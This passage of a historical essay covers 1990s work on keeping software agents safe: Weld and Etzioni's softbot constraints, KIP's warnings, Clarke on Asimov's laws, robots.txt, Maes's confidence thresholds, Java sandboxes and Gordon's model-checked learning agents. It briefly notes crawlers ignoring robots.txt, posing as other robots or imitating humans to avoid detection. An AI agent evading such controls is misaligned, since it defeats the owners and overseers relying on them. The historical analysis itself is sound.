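Weld and Etzioni explicitly adopt the assumptions of classical planning: the agent has complete information, nothing else changes the world, and actions are indivisible and have predictable effects. They call weakening the first two the most important question they leave open. They don't work through what would go wrong without these assumptions, but the backup constraint from their own example shows how heavily their approach relies on them.

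The first limit is that the `dont-disturb` definition relies on complete information. It protects an instance of a condition only if that instance follows from the description of the starting state. If the softbot has never listed a folder's contents, its description doesn't imply that any particular file exists there, so the definition, applied as written, protects none of the files in it. The softbot is therefore less restricted when it knows less. A designer could instead protect every file that might exist, but the softbot would then have to inspect a folder before doing almost anything to it.

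The assumption that nothing else changes the world fails on any shared machine. If the softbot archives `paper.tex` and the author adds a page before the softbot deletes the file, the condition "on tape or still a file" remains true, but the new page is lost. Clean-up has the same weakness, because a colleague may open a file while it is uncompressed and lose access when the softbot compresses it again.

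The effects of actions are not entirely predictable either. In the model, archiving a file always puts a copy on tape. A real tape may be full or damaged, and an agent that carries out its plan without checking will delete the original anyway. Uncertainty about these effects became central to other researchers' reply in 2001 and 2002.

Weld and Etzioni's list of assumptions omits one, that somebody will name every condition that matters. The paper does not discuss how a user would know that none was missing. One way to avoid this task would be to apply `restore` to every fact in the agent's description of the world, so that the agent must put everything back except what the goal requires it to change. This would take care of open drawers and uncompressed files that nobody thought to mention, but it wouldn't save `paper.tex`, since a softbot that had deleted the only copy would find no way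 to restore the text and would drop the clean-up goal.

### A planner that gave warnings

The earlier work on goal conflict that Weld and Etzioni credit had already dealt with some of these difficulties differently. *The Berkeley UNIX Consultant Project* (Wilensky, Chin and colleagues, 1988) describes KIP, a planner that Marc Luria built to supply the Consultant's answers. When a user asked how to free up disk space, KIP could find only one plan, deleting files with `rm`. The Consultant suggested this and warned that deleted files cannot be recovered. Weld and Etzioni's softbot received almost the same request six years later.

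KIP produced the warning by comparing its plan with the user's "interests". Luria's *Expressing Concern* explains that a goal is specific, such as preserving the contents of one named file, while an interest is general, such as preserving the contents of one's files. Users seldom state their interests, so KIP assumed them. An interest is close to a `dont-disturb` constraint with a variable.

Luria gave KIP a store of "concerns", which recorded the things most likely to go wrong with each command, because he thought checking every effect of a plan against every interest would be hopelessly inefficient. He drew the concerns from his own experience of Unix and from conversations with colleagues. Each had a number from one to ten that reflected how likely and how serious the problem was. KIP ignored minor concerns, attached warnings for moderate ones, and changed the plan or looked for another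 when the concern was serious. If it found nothing better, it could offer the faulty plan with a warning and let the user decide. KIP also took account of what the user intended, so if someone asked to delete a file, it didn't warn them that they would lose it.

KIP could thus weigh one harm against another, which the 1994 constraints cannot do, and Luria designed it for users who leave most facts unstated. But it could miss any danger he hadn't thought to record. The softbot's planner would check every deletion in its action descriptions, even if nobody had expected that command to cause trouble. The advances Weld and Etzioni claim are a precise meaning for the constraints, a way to build them into standard planners, and an analysis of the computation they require.

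KIP's method also relied on a person reading the warning before typing the command. An agent that types its own commands must respond to a moderate concern by going ahead, refusing, or stopping to ask.

Wilensky and colleagues explain that the Consultant refused to tell users how to crash the system because its designers had given it a fixed ranking, with "staying alive" above its role as a consultant. In Asimov's terms, they had put the third law above the second.

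### Software safety

Weld and Etzioni also ask how the safety of agents relates to software safety in general, citing a 1986 survey of that field by the computer scientist Nancy Leveson, but they do not answer the question. Leveson's survey dealt with computers that control critical processes in real time, where a fault can injure people. Engineers can study such a system's fixed program, together with the machine it controls, before anyone switches it on. They cannot study a softbot's commands in advance, because the softbot generates new ones for each request. The 1994 proposal has the planner do part of this examination for every plan.

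A softbot's planner code, action descriptions and list of constraints stay the same from one request to the next, so engineers could examine them in advance, as they would any other critical software. The paper includes no method for finding errors in them, such as an effect missing from the description of a command.

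## Other worries about agents on the early Internet, 1993 to 1999

Weld and Etzioni worried mainly that an agent might destroy something, such as the only copy of a file. Others who dealt with agents in the 1990s had different worries. Web administrators saw badly written programs overload their servers. Interface designers thought users might lose control of their own computers, and anyone who let in a program from another machine had to consider what it might read or send back. Most of their remedies did not involve planning or logic.

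### Clarke's case against built-in laws

Clarke's two-part analysis of Asimov's laws appeared in *IEEE Computer* in December 1993 and January 1994, about half a year before Weld and Etzioni's call to arms. Clarke treated the stories as a long thought experiment in design and concluded that a set of rules could not reliably control a semi-autonomous machine.

Besides containing ambiguous words, rules can deadlock. In "Runaround", a robot has a weak order to approach a dangerous place and a strong drive to protect itself, so it circles at the distance where the two balance. Rules can also fail because a robot knows too little. In another story, a man tells one robot to add a chemical to milk and a second robot to serve it, and the drinker dies, though neither robot knowingly harmed anyone. Human values also change, so the rules may need revising later, which is hard if their effects are scattered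 throughout a system.

Clarke also tried to write down the rules that Asimov's robots seemed to follow in practice, and found that he needed several more laws. One forbids a robot to act unless its actions are subject to the laws. Another forbids it to help build a robot that is not subject to them, and others cover its assigned duties and its obedience to supervising robots. Each addition brought new ambiguities. He expected any real set of laws would have to come out of a political process, which would probably produce "fuzzy generalities" that no programmer could implement.

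Fiction is weak evidence for such a general conclusion, because Asimov needed laws that failed in interesting ways for his plots. Weld and Etzioni's constraints also avoid two of the difficulties, since they have an exact meaning and `dont-disturb` constraints never conflict with one another.

But the poisoned milk has a close parallel on a shared computer. Suppose `paper.tex` is stored on both disk and tape, and two softbots each respect the backup constraint. One deletes the disk copy because the file is on tape, while the other erases the tape because the file is on disk. Each plan is safe according to that softbot's description of the world, but together they destroy both copies.

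Another story Clarke discusses concerns robots built without the half of the first law that forbids harm through inaction. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight toward a person, knowing it could catch it in time, and then choose not to. The `dont-disturb` constraint leaves out the same half. A softbot might schedule a command that deletes `paper.tex` at midnight. If the description of the scheduling command lists only its immediate effect, a new entry in a queue, the planner finds no violation, and the file is still on the disk when the plan ends.

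Clarke preferred to use the laws as guidelines for the people who design, test and maintain machines. He wanted legislators to settle in advance who would be liable for harm, and professional societies to revise their codes of ethics. He also wanted a second layer of controls to check that the first was working, and thought people should make any decision that nobody could reduce to a known procedure. Clarke argued that many existing systems, such as those controlling chemical processes, already acted on the world directly enough to need these measures, even though they were not intelligent robots. He counted lost jobs and damaged reputations as harm, as well as injuries.

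### Crawlers and the people who paid for them

Web crawlers could overload the servers they visited. A crawler, also called a robot or a spider at the time, fetches a page, then every page linked from it, and repeats this for each new page. Koster (1995), in *Robots in the Web*, describes the effect on his own server at Nexor, a British company. When he simulated twenty retrievals at once, the machine became very slow within minutes. In the week he wrote the paper, a visiting robot sent a rapid series of requests, and the server, which had been running well for weeks, crashed after 170 of them.

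Many of these problems came from careless programming. Some robots kept no record of where they had been and fetched the same files again. Others got stuck in what Koster calls black holes, where a script answers every request with a page that links to another page, without end. Some scripts also performed an action when fetched, such as recording a vote, so a robot that followed every link could vote by accident while its author thought it was only reading.

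Robots also caused problems for people who had no dealings with them. In October 1994 a developer announced on a mailing list that his spider would hit servers "fairly hard". Fielding (1994), then a graduate student at the University of California, replied that this was irresponsible. He pointed out that the spider would slow every network connection between the two sites, and that other people were paying for that capacity. He suggested running it on the server's local network, or at least making it wait 15 to 30 seconds between requests.

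In a mailing-list post of February 1994, *Important: Spiders, Robots and Web Wanderers*, Koster accepted that robots "will never go away" and set up a page of information about them rather than trying to get them banned. In his guidelines, he asked robot authors to consider whether the world needed another robot, to make theirs identify itself, to test it locally, and to share the results. He framed the ethical question as whether a robot's benefits justified the burden it placed on others.

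The guidelines gave a server's owner no way to tell a running robot to stay out of certain places. For that, Koster proposed a plain text file with a fixed name, `robots.txt`, at the top level of the server. The robots mailing list reached a consensus on the format on 30 June 1994, and he set it out in *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994), on The Web Robots Pages. One of the examples there reads, without its comments:

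```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /cyberworld/map/

User-agent: cybermapper
Disallow:
```

A robot that follows the convention fetches this file and looks for a record with its own name on the `User-agent` line or, if there is none, the record marked with an asterisk. Each `Disallow` line gives the beginning of the addresses the robot must skip, so `/help` rules out both `/help.html` and `/help/index.html`, while `/help/` rules out only the second. An empty `Disallow` line permits everything. In the example, the map is an endless supply of generated pages, and all robots must keep out of it except one called cybermapper, which can navigate it. If the file is missing, every robot may visit the whole site.

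The server does not enforce these lines and will send a forbidden page to any robot that requests it. According to the document, the convention is "not enforced by anybody". A robot could ignore the file or identify itself as another robot that has broader permissions.

The robot exclusion convention spread quickly. Koster reported in *ANNOUNCE: A Standard for Robot Exclusion*, on 3 July 1994, that most robots in operation already used it or had authors who had promised to adopt it soon. There were only about twenty documented spiders that year, and their authors read the same mailing lists. Koster also kept a public list of active robots, which put some pressure on anyone whose program misbehaved. Complying took little work, and the exclusion file could also help robot authors by steering their programs away from black holes.

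The `robots.txt` convention specified which pages a robot should avoid, but not how quickly it could fetch the others, so a robot could obey the file and still crash a server. Koster (1996) reports in *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion* that the accepted practice by then was to wait at least thirty seconds between requests. At that rate, the 170 requests that brought down his server would have taken almost an hour and a half. But thirty seconds was too fast for some sites and too slow for others. People had suggested adding a line to the file to set the delay, and Koster thought that any such line should be optional.

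He considered it a more painful problem that only a server's administrator could normally edit its `robots.txt`. A user who wanted robots to leave one page alone had to ask the administrator, and administrators were often unwilling or unable to help. He recommended letting authors put the instruction in the page itself.

### Eichmann's rules for web agents

David Eichmann of the University of Houston–Clear Lake, who had written a web robot, or spider, argues in *Ethical Web Agents* that critics had asked only how to limit the resources a robot used, when they should have asked what would make the web more useful. By February 1994 his spider had mapped some 36,000 web documents and the links between them. Only one other document linked to each of 59 per cent of these, so people looking for information had to go from page to page and often retrace their steps. A good index could therefore reduce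 traffic overall, even though building it caused some.

Eichmann's paper presents Koster's guidelines alongside the Washington softbot rules, which it summarises as safety, tidiness, thrift and vigilance. This is an early case of somebody outside AI planning taking up the 1994 proposal, though Eichmann adopted the headings without the logic. He also changed the meaning of "vigilance", which Weld and Etzioni had used for preventing people from harming themselves. In Eichmann's version, an agent should not let a user's request have consequences the user didn't anticipate, such as large bills from services that charged a fee.

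Eichmann thought neither set of rules quite suited what the web was becoming, and wrote separate rules for two kinds of program. A service agent builds something for general use, such as an index. It should identify its operator, share its results, limit its requests to a pace the server can handle, respect the server's restrictions, and be accurate and up to date. A user agent works for one person. It should identify itself, moderate its requests, send each question to a suitable server, and guard against unexpected consequences.

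He admitted that the rules for service agents conflict with one another. An index that respects every restriction and visits servers rarely will be incomplete and out of date, and nobody will use it. He also assumed that people would run agents whatever the rules, even if the agents had to imitate human users to avoid detection.

Koster was much more critical of user agents. He argued that an index serves the whole community, whereas a user's own robot loads other people's servers for that user alone, and millions of people might eventually have one. Its author also couldn't fix a bug in every copy after release, because not everyone would install the new version. He thought nobody should distribute such robots to the public, and had persuaded some developers to cancel their releases. He was more accepting of research on intelligent agents, provided the agents were selective about where they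 searched. This is like looking up a few bookshops in the telephone directory and visiting those, whereas using the robots he objected to is like asking for the book in every shop in the area.

### Trust and the feeling of control

At the MIT Media Laboratory, Maes was building agents for e-mail and calendars, where a mistake would most likely harm the user. Most software then worked by direct manipulation, in which nothing happens until a person types or clicks. In *Intelligent Software*, Maes argues that untrained people could not manage increasingly complicated systems this way and would have to delegate to agents. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, a leading advocate of direct manipulation, had objected that users of a sophisticated agent would feel they had lost control and no longer understood what was happening.

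Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, accepted this as an objection to agents that are highly capable and autonomous from the start. They proposed an agent that begins with almost no knowledge and learns by watching the user. Each time the user acts, for example by saving a message in a certain folder, the agent stores a description of the situation and the action. When a new message arrives, the agent finds the most similar stored situations, perhaps the five closest, and uses them to predict what the user will do.

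It also calculates a confidence level for the prediction. This depends on how close the best matching example is compared with the closest example of a different action, on how many of the similar situations agree, and on how many are similar enough to count. The user sets two thresholds for each kind of action:

- Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests the action and waits for approval.
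- Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it goes ahead without asking, and lists what it did in a report that the user can read.

Maes and Kozierok suggest that users set higher "do-it" thresholds for actions that are harder to reverse. For example, if a user sets the threshold at 0.7 for filing messages and 0.99 for deleting them, an agent that is 0.9 confident in both cases files one message by itself and asks before deleting the other. The agent can also explain itself by pointing to earlier situations in which the user did the same thing.

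The thresholds give an agent a third option, besides acting and refusing, that Weld and Etzioni's planner lacked. But the confidence level measures how likely the user is to take an action, not how much damage the action would do. If someone habitually deletes old mail without a backup, the agent will learn to do the same with growing confidence. Maes later listed as open questions whether agents should automate their owners' bad habits or teach them better ones, and who would decide what "better" meant. She also asked whether users should be responsible for what their agents did. She had a commercial interest in the answers, as a founder of one of the first companies to sell agent software.

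Maes's view of how much a user needs to understand varied with the kind of agent. In her 1994 survey of agents inspired by animal behaviour, she wrote that it was less important for users to inspect the internal structures behind an agent's actions. That is reasonable for a robot that follows walls, but harder to accept for a program that answers someone's mail.

In *How Might People Interact with Agents* (1997), first published in July 1994, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman expected the main difficulties with agents to be social. He separated the technical task of making sure that agents really are under control from the task of reassuring users that they are, by giving them an accurate picture of what the agents are doing. He thought an agent should get explicit permission for anything expensive or unwanted, and that the user should be able to trace what it did and undo it. He expected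 people to want constant reports at first and to find them annoying later, so he wanted the amount of reporting to be adjustable.

Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to do all this. His requirement that users be able to undo unwarranted actions also has the same weakness as `restore`, because it doesn't help when an action is irreversible. A well-designed display could also reassure the user of an agent that was in fact out of control. Norman saw a version of this danger in agents with human faces and voices, which lead people to expect human understanding. He thought such agents were acceptable if they didn't deceive anyone, but he wanted users to have an alternative.

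The argument continued for several years. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, published an objection to agents in 1995. In 1997, Shneiderman and Maes publicly debated direct manipulation versus agents, and Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum examined how agents affect their users' autonomy.

### Programs that arrive from elsewhere

Koster explained that a web robot, despite names like "spider" and "wanderer," runs on one machine and only sends out requests. He said the name "worm" was misleading because it suggested something like the Internet worm, which copied itself from computer to computer. A mobile agent, by contrast, stops running on one machine, travels over the network with its data, and continues on another, where it can search a large database locally and return with only the answer.

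A machine that receives an agent from elsewhere runs a stranger's program. Norman asked how anyone could guard against error, malice or prying when agents might arrive without the owner's knowledge, perhaps inside an e-mail message. He had seen a demonstration of a mail system in which an agent travelled with a message, asked the recipient for permission to search their address book, and sent the results back to the sender. The demonstrators meant no harm, but Norman pointed out that such an agent could ask permission to do one thing and then do another.

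A request for permission therefore protects the recipient only if the recipient's own machine enforces the answer. The best-known system of the decade that worked this way was Java, a programming language that Sun Microsystems introduced in 1995. A web page could include a small Java program, called an applet, which the visitor's browser ran inside a "sandbox". The sandbox stopped the applet from reading or writing the visitor's files and let it open network connections only to the machine it had come from. Applets were a simple kind of mobile program because they travelled only once, but they raised the same problem for the machine that received them.

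A sandbox blocks whole classes of action, including harmless ones, so it doesn't require a definition of harm. This makes it easier to trust than a `dont-disturb` constraint, but much less useful for an assistant. For example, a softbot that could not write to the disk could not delete `paper.tex`, but it also could not free up disk space.

A sandbox also does not protect the agent from the machine it visits. Whoever controls that machine can read or change the agent's instructions and data. If an agent carries the highest price its owner will pay for an airline ticket, a dishonest seller could read that price before making an offer. Etzioni and Weld kept their softbot from moving to other machines for a similar reason, to protect its users' goals.

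### One request, four kinds of harm

These writers would have differed in how they judged the softbot's search for a researcher's e-mail address. The softbot searches bibliographic databases and netfind without deleting or changing anything, so it satisfies the backup constraint and would satisfy most others of that kind.

By Koster's standard, the search burdens other people because it uses several of their servers for the benefit of one user. It is better than blind crawling, since the softbot can select which services to query, but a million softbots doing the same would be a serious load. Norman would want the user to be able to see which databases the program had consulted and to approve any that charged a fee. The researcher may not want strangers to find the address. Norman wrote about privacy at length, but neither a harm constraint on files nor a `robots.txt` file on the user's side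 of the network would protect the researcher.

Of these remedies, only the sandbox restrains a program whose author does not intend to cooperate. The others depend on the people who write the program. A softbot follows `dont-disturb` only if its programmers build the check into its planner, and the thresholds in Maes and Kozierok's agents work only because the designers put them there. A crawler keeps out of a directory because its author chose to honour `robots.txt`.

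## Checking agents that learn, 1998 to 2000

Diana Gordon wanted an agent that could learn while at work and still come with a guarantee about what it would never do. Neither Maes and Kozierok's e-mail agents, which learned, nor Weld and Etzioni's planner, which offered guarantees, did both.

Diana Gordon came to the problem from machine learning. ML Anthology's *Gordon, Diana F* lists her papers in that field from 1989 onward, including two about plans that react to their surroundings. Her 1998 conference paper, *Well-Behaved Borgs, Bolos, and Berserkers*, introduced the idea that some kinds of learning cannot break a property that held before the learning took place. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2000, extended the idea to agents that run indefinitely and added new algorithms and experiments. The 2000 paper explicitly responds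 to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms.

An agent in the field will meet situations its designer didn't foresee, so it must be able to change its plan. But a check made before release applies only to the old plan. Gordon mentions that members of the Soar project, which built a general-purpose AI system, told her that even a simple learning mechanism could make their system much less predictable. The agent could check its new plan from scratch, but it might need to act before the check finished.

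One of Gordon's examples is an antivirus program that evolves better ways to fight viruses but must not become something like a virus itself. Another is a 1991 telephone outage. By her account, AT&T changed how it used its own generators to help New York's overloaded electric utilities, and lost its own power as a result. Its network then failed, which disrupted air traffic. People made the change to the generators by hand, but she expected software to make more such changes in future.

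Gordon called an agent "Asimovian" if, after learning, it could check reasonably quickly that it still had the properties its users had defined. She thought Asimov's first law was too general to check until somebody turned it into a testable property, such as "Never delete a user's file."

### Verify, field, learn, reverify, repair

Gordon's agents follow finite-state plans. An engineer can write the first plan, or an evolutionary algorithm can produce it. The algorithm starts with a population of random plans, makes small random changes to some of them, scores the results in a simulation, and keeps the better ones. A plan can score well by doing its job and still sometimes do something terrible.

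A model checker therefore examines the chosen plan before the agent is released, and the plan is repaired if it violates a property. In the field, the agent carries out the plan and keeps learning, but now it has only one plan and makes one small change at a time. It reverifies the plan after each change. If the check fails, the agent either returns to the old plan and tries a different change, or keeps the change and repairs the plan another way. A failed check can supply a counterexample, a sequence of actions that violates the property, to guide this choice.

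In a footnote, Gordon objects to a simpler safeguard, which would let the agent learn without restriction and block any forbidden action at the last moment. The objection is that nobody would know whether the plan still worked without that action. A blocked action in the middle of a task might leave the agent with no sensible next step. Blocking also can't enforce a property that requires an action to happen.

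### Two rovers and a lander

Gordon's main example resembles the Pathfinder mission to Mars, but with two rovers. Rover F travels far from the lander, L, to collect samples and data. Rover I, the intermediary, carries them from F to L, which transmits data to Earth.

| Agent | States | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Rover F | Collecting, delivering | F-collect, F-deliver |
| Rover I | Receiving, delivering | I-receive, I-deliver |
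| Lander L | Transmitting, pausing, receiving | L-transmit, L-pause, L-receive |

At each step, every agent picks an action that its current state allows, observes what the others did, and moves to its next state. In its transmitting state, for example, the lander may transmit or pause. If agent I is receiving, the lander moves to its receiving state after transmitting or to its pausing state after pausing. If agent I is delivering, the lander stays in its transmitting state.

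Gordon asks whether the three plans together have two properties:

- P1: Rover I never delivers while the lander is transmitting. This keeps the lander from having to take in new data while it sends old data.
- P2: Whenever rover F delivers, the lander eventually executes its receive action.

To find out, a program combines the plans into one. Each state of the combined plan is a triple, such as "F collecting, I receiving, L transmitting", so there are at most 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states. Gordon remarks that most readers would still find it difficult or impossible to answer the question by looking at the diagrams. Her model checker verified both properties.

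The lander's plan alone is not enough to establish P1, because it allows the lander to transmit while rover I delivers. P1 holds for the combined plans because the step that sends rover I to its delivering state also sends the lander from transmitting to receiving.

P1 is an Invariance property, which says that something never happens. P2 is a Response property, which says that a trigger is always followed by a response. In symbols:

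P1 = □¬(I-deliver ∧ L-transmit)

P2 = □(F-deliver → ◇L-receive)

The symbol □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", and → means "if … then". Let *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, … be an endless sequence in which each *x* records what all the agents do at one step. The Invariance property □¬*p* holds for the sequence if *p* is false at every step. The Response property □(*p* → ◇*q*) holds if, whenever *p* is true at a step, *q* is true at that step or a later one.

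A plan *S* has a property *P*, written *S* ⊨ *P*, if *P* holds for every sequence the plan allows. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so the lander could wait a million steps before receiving and still satisfy P2.

### Learning that removes behaviour

If the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander might learn to stop using it by deleting L-transmit from its plan. Gordon shows that the lander would not need to reverify anything after this deletion.

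Let Seq(*S*) be the set of all endless sequences that plan *S* allows, and let *S*′ be the plan after learning. Deleting an action can rule out sequences but can't create any, so *S* already allowed every sequence that *S*′ allows, and Seq(*S*′) ⊆ Seq(*S*). If *P* holds for every sequence in Seq(*S*), it also holds for every sequence in Seq(*S*′), so *S*′ ⊨ *P*.

The same reasoning covers deleting a transition between two states or narrowing the condition for taking it. It holds for every property Gordon's logic can express and for plans of any size, and still holds when several agents learn separately.

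Deleting a transition on the way from F's delivery to the lander's receipt doesn't break P2, even though the response can no longer be reached by that route. The deletion also removes every sequence that used the route, and P2 already held for the sequences that remain.

The definition counts only endless sequences, so it excludes any run in which an agent gets stuck. If the lander deleted L-receive, the only action it can take in its receiving state, it would freeze there, and P2 would remain formally true even if F had just delivered a sample. Gordon excludes such plans by assumption. She requires the learner to make sure every state still has an instruction for whatever the other agents may do, and to check that the new plan isn't useless. She was still working on a quick way to check for uselessness.

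Working through the broken transmitter case by hand reveals another problem, which Gordon does not discuss. In her plans, rover I starts delivering only after a step in which F delivers and the lander transmits, and this step can't occur once the lander has deleted L-transmit. After any delivery already under way, rover I stays in its receiving state and never delivers again. P2 remains true because the lander still executes L-receive regularly, as its own plan requires, even though there is nothing for it to receive.

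The theorem is still correct. The original plans already allowed the lander to pause every time it could have transmitted, with the same result. Deleting L-transmit made this the only possible outcome. Gordon's guarantee covers only properties that hold in every sequence, and the samples reached the lander in only some of them.

### Learning that adds or moves behaviour

Learning can also add a transition or widen the condition for taking one, and neither change is safe in general. For example, adding a reachable transition that uses a forbidden action breaks an Invariance property.

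Many useful changes move a condition from one transition to another out of the same state. Gordon imagines that rover I gets stuck at the lander and cannot meet F for a while. It could learn to stay in its delivering state when it would previously have returned to receiving.

In a single plan, this kind of change preserves Invariance properties as long as the condition moves to an existing transition or to one that keeps the agent in its current state. The agent could already take the same actions from that state, and the change makes no new states reachable, so the agent cannot reach a forbidden action that it couldn't reach before.

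Response properties can fail after learning because the agent may enter a loop. In one of Gordon's counterexamples, the property requires that action *a* is always eventually followed by action *d*. Before learning, taking *a* moves the agent from state 2 to state 3, and *d* always follows. The agent then learns to stay in state 2 when it takes *a*. The new plan allows it to take *b* and then repeat *a* forever without taking *d*.

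| Change to a single plan | Invariance | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an action or transition, or narrow a condition | Safe | Safe |
| Move a condition to an existing transition, or stay in the current state | Safe | May fail |
| Add a transition, widen a condition, or move a condition to a new transition that leads to another state | May fail | May fail |

When each agent has its own plan, the changes in the middle row lose their guarantee for Invariance as well. Suppose the lander learns to stay in its transmitting state where it would have moved to receiving. At the start, F is collecting, rover I is receiving and the lander is transmitting. In the first step, F delivers, rover I receives and the lander transmits. Rover I then moves to its delivering state as before, but the lander stays in its transmitting state. Gordon gives this example to show that the agents can now reach a new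 combination of states, and P1 can fail on the next step, when rover I has to deliver and the lander may transmit.

The lander's change would pass as safe if its plan were the only one. Only deletions and narrowed conditions are still guaranteed to be safe when agents work as a team. After any other change, an agent has to recombine the plans and check them. Gordon gives this job to the agent with the most computing power, in this case the lander.

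### Checking only what changed

Gordon, by then using the name Diana Spears, explained incremental reverification in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI. In her example, an agent must always stay a certain distance from another agent, and a model checker has confirmed that its whole plan ensures this. The agent then learns to replace "move from location 3 to location 4" with "move from location 3 to location 6". Because this changes one condition in a very large plan, the agent should have to reverify only that part and whatever depends on it.

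Gordon's general method has three steps:

1. Update the combined plan only where the changed state and the changed action occur together.
2. Start the new search from the combined states that contain the changed state, leaving out any that the original check found unreachable.
3. From each of these, take the changed action first, and then search everything that can follow it.

The method can skip whatever comes before the change, because the earlier check covered it and the change doesn't affect it. For Invariance properties, the search can also stop whenever it reaches a state that the earlier check visited, since every action reachable from there has already passed. It can't stop there for Response properties, because they depend on the order of actions. For example, a state that was harmless before any delivery may be a problem after one.

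In the worst case, this doesn't shorten the search, because the whole plan may lie downstream of the change. Gordon also claims the method is reliable only for properties that look forward in time, like P2, or that ignore order, like P1. She leaves out properties that look backward, such as "every *p* is preceded by a *q*".

This gap makes it hard to combine Gordon's work with the 1994 proposal. Weld and Etzioni's main example allows a softbot to delete a file that is already on tape. Expressed as a rule about the order of actions, this means that archiving must precede deletion, which is a backward-looking property. Gordon's own version, "Never delete a user's file", is an Invariance property and fits her method, but it would also forbid deleting files with good backups.

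For an agent that widens a condition in a single plan, she has even faster tests that need no search. If the property is an Invariance property, the agent only has to check whether any newly allowed action is forbidden, and this test is exact. She notes that it resembles Weld and Etzioni's method, which also examines each addition to a plan before accepting it.

The fast test for Response properties is cruder. It never approves a harmful change, but it may reject harmless ones. Suppose the property again requires *d* after every *a*, and the agent widens a transition that used to allow only *d* so that it also allows *c*. The required *d* may always have happened at that transition, so a sequence such as *a*, *b*, *b*, *c* might now continue without a *d*. The test rejects the change without checking whether a *d* would come later anyway or whether an *a* can come before the transition. It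 also rejects any change that adds a new trigger.

### How much time the shortcuts saved

Gordon tested these methods on randomly generated plans. Each test used three agents, with 25 or 45 states each, and twelve possible combinations of actions. With 45 states per agent, the combined plan has 45³ = 91,125 states. She used five Invariance and five Response properties and ran each method six times on each relevant property, for a total of thirty runs per method at each plan size. All the methods received the same plans and changes.

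She built the plans to have the required property before learning. To make the Response properties hold, she removed every trigger, so at first there was nothing to respond to. A program then made one random change, and she timed the reverification.

In one set of experiments, each change redirected a single entry in one agent's plan. With 45 states per agent, full reverification took an average of 0.40 seconds for Invariance properties, including the time to recombine the plans. The incremental method took less than 0.002 seconds. For Response properties, it cut the time from 0.77 seconds to 0.09. None of these changes violated a property, so the experiments did not test whether the methods would catch a real error.

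The second set widened a condition in a plan shared by all three agents. The table gives the average times with 45 states per agent.

| Property | Full check | Search from the change | Fast test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | 0.205 seconds | 0.000003 seconds | 0.000002 seconds |
| Response | 2,871 seconds | 2,424 seconds | 0.000006 seconds |

Gordon's largest claimed speed-up, about half a billion times, is in the bottom row, where the full check took nearly 48 minutes and the fast test took six millionths of a second. That speed-up applies to one algorithm, one kind of change and one kind of property. The more thorough incremental search reduced the time for the same task by about 16 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

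The full check also found every error in the plan, an average of more than 12,500 per run, while the fast test returned a single verdict. In the first set of experiments, which had no errors, a full check of equally large plans for Response properties took less than a second. This suggests that most of the 48 minutes was spent listing errors after the first one. An agent that only needs to know whether to reject a change could stop at the first error. Compared with a full check of 0.77 seconds, the fast test would still be about 130,000 times as fast.

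The fast test saved time but raised many false alarms. Gordon reports that 33 per cent of its predictions were wrong for the smaller plans and 50 per cent for the larger ones. It raised an alarm in about 22 of the 30 runs at each size. If her percentages refer to all 30 runs, about 15 of the 22 alarms about changes to the larger plans were false.

She argues that the speed makes up for much of this. An agent could try many changes in turn and find one that passes the fast test before the full check had finished with the first. It could also run the full check whenever the fast test rejected a change, and save time only when the change passed. Both answers are reasonable if the agent has plenty of good alternatives. They are less reassuring if a rover needs one particular change to get out of trouble and the fast test rejects it, since the rover would then have to wait for the full check.

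There was no such trade-off for Invariance properties, because the fast test was exact and about 100,000 times as fast as the full check. Gordon points out that many important applications need only properties of this kind.

### What the checks leave undone

Each additional agent multiplies the number of combined states. Ten agents with 45 states each would have up to 45¹⁰, or about 34 million billion. Other researchers had found ways to check a system with as many as 10¹²⁰ states without visiting them one by one. But Gordon says many of these techniques had limited uses, few were fully automatic, and none was designed to recheck agents quickly after they learned.

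An agent using her methods can tell that a change is unacceptable and try another, but the paper leaves repairing a plan when no acceptable change is found to future work. The methods also assume that agents take turns learning, and do not cover plans with random elements or properties with deadlines.

People must also supply the properties. In her list of future work, Gordon asks which properties would best express Asimov's laws, and says that Weld and Etzioni's suggestions were only a start. A reasonable-looking property can easily miss its purpose. P2, for example, was presumably meant to ensure that samples reach the lander, but it mentions only two actions, and the lander can perform its part without receiving a sample.

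Gordon later became more doubtful about the approach. She told Muehlhauser that she had always found formal methods hard to scale to complex real-world problems, and that she had come to favour checking systems while they run. She called self-repair critical to building trustworthy adaptive systems. She also said that researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had followed up a talk she gave there around 2000. They replaced her logical properties with ones from control engineering, such as stability, and monitored the system's inputs and outputs as it ran. Gordon, by then named Spears, also served on a 2008–2009 panel of AI researchers that considered the safety of autonomous systems.

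### Remote Agent, 1999

While Gordon was working with imaginary rovers, NASA let an AI system control a real spacecraft. *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence* (Menzies and Pecheur, 2004) describes the system, Remote Agent, which ran the probe Deep Space One for two days in 1999, some 60 million miles from Earth. Its planner turned general goals into detailed activities. A second program, the executive, carried out the plan by issuing commands to the rest of the spacecraft. A third monitored the hardware and diagnosed faults. If a fault made the plan impossible and simple remedies failed, the executive requested a new plan that took the damage into account.

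Engineers had used model checking on part of this software early in its development. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the model checker SPIN found five concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with one another. The developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. Gordon's full check for Response properties used the same basic search algorithm as SPIN.

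SPIN could not read the original program, which was written in LISP, so people had to simplify it and translate it by hand. This took substantial effort. Menzies and Pecheur describe this effort as a general drawback of model checking. If engineers leave too much detail in the model, the search becomes too large to finish, but if they remove too much, they may remove the error they are looking for. Finding the right balance usually takes several attempts and considerable expertise.

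Despite the checks before the flight, Remote Agent froze when it first took control of the probe. Two parts of its executive had deadlocked, each waiting for the other. This could happen only if certain events occurred in an unlikely order, which they had never done in a year of extensive testing. Controllers reactivated the system two days later, and it met all its objectives.

The deadlock was in a part of the software that the first round of model checking had not covered. After the flight, a second team quickly found the fault with model checking. It had the same form as one of the five errors found in the first round.

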